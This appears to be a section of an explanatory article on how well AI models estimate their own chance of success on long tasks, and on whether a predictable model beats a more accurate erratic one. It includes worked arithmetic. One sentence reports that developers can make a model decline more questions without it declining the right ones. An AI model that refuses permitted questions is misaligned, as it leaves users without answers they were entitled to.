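The two studies found different changes in confidence during long tasks. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, on successful and failed tasks alike. One possible reason is that the Sonnet models judged their own work in progress, while a separate copy of Opus judged work it hadn't done. The models and tasks also differed. In both studies, a change in confidence partway through was a poor reason to stop the work.

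The expectation that a capable system should know its limits may also be based on humans, though people aren't especially good at this themselves. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment with trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models predicted their own accuracy about as well as people did, or better. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. The November 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis suggest that developers can make a model decline more questions, but not that it declines the right ones.

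Users who want to rely on a model's warnings can test them by recording its estimated chance of success on each task and whether it succeeded. If tasks with a 90% estimate fail about as often as those with a 60% estimate, the estimates don't help users decide which results to check.

### Choosing between accuracy and predictability

Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable system whose failures follow a pattern is much easier to deploy than a more accurate one whose failures don't. Rabanser and colleagues also prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. Whether they are right depends on how much harm mistakes do, how easy they are to check for, and how well users know the pattern.

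Suppose the erratic model gets 95 of 100 tasks right, with its five failures scattered at random. The steady model gets 85 right, and its 15 failures are all counting tasks. Users give the steady model everything except the counting, which they leave undone. If a right answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts α, as before, the erratic model scores 95 − 5α and the steady one 85. The steady model is better if a mistake does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good (α > 2). If people benefit from doing the counting themselves, the steady model is better at even lower values of α.

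That calculation assumes users recognize every counting task. If they miss three of the 15, the steady model scores 85 − 3α, and α must be greater than 5 for it to beat the erratic model. If they miss five, the steady model makes as many mistakes as the erratic one and gets fewer tasks right, so it is worse whatever the value of α. The advantage of a predictable model therefore depends on how well its users know where it fails, and the teaching experiment shows that people can learn a pattern and still apply it to the wrong tasks.

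The erratic model is more useful when its answers are easy to check. Suppose users check all 100 answers and discard the wrong ones, and the effort of checking each answer is equivalent to a fraction k of the value of a right answer. The model is then worth 95 − 100k, which is more than the steady model's 85 if k is less than a tenth. Programmers with good automatic tests can often check answers that easily, but a lawyer who has to read every cited case can't.

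A buyer won't always have to choose between accuracy and predictability. In the ADeLe tests, the least accurate model got 10% of the questions right and was also one of the hardest to predict, with an AUC of 0.79. GPT-4o was the easiest to predict, at 0.88, and got 71% right. OpenAI's o1 got 84% right and was only slightly harder to predict, at 0.85. People can also predict failures that don't resemble a person's, once the pattern is clear to them.
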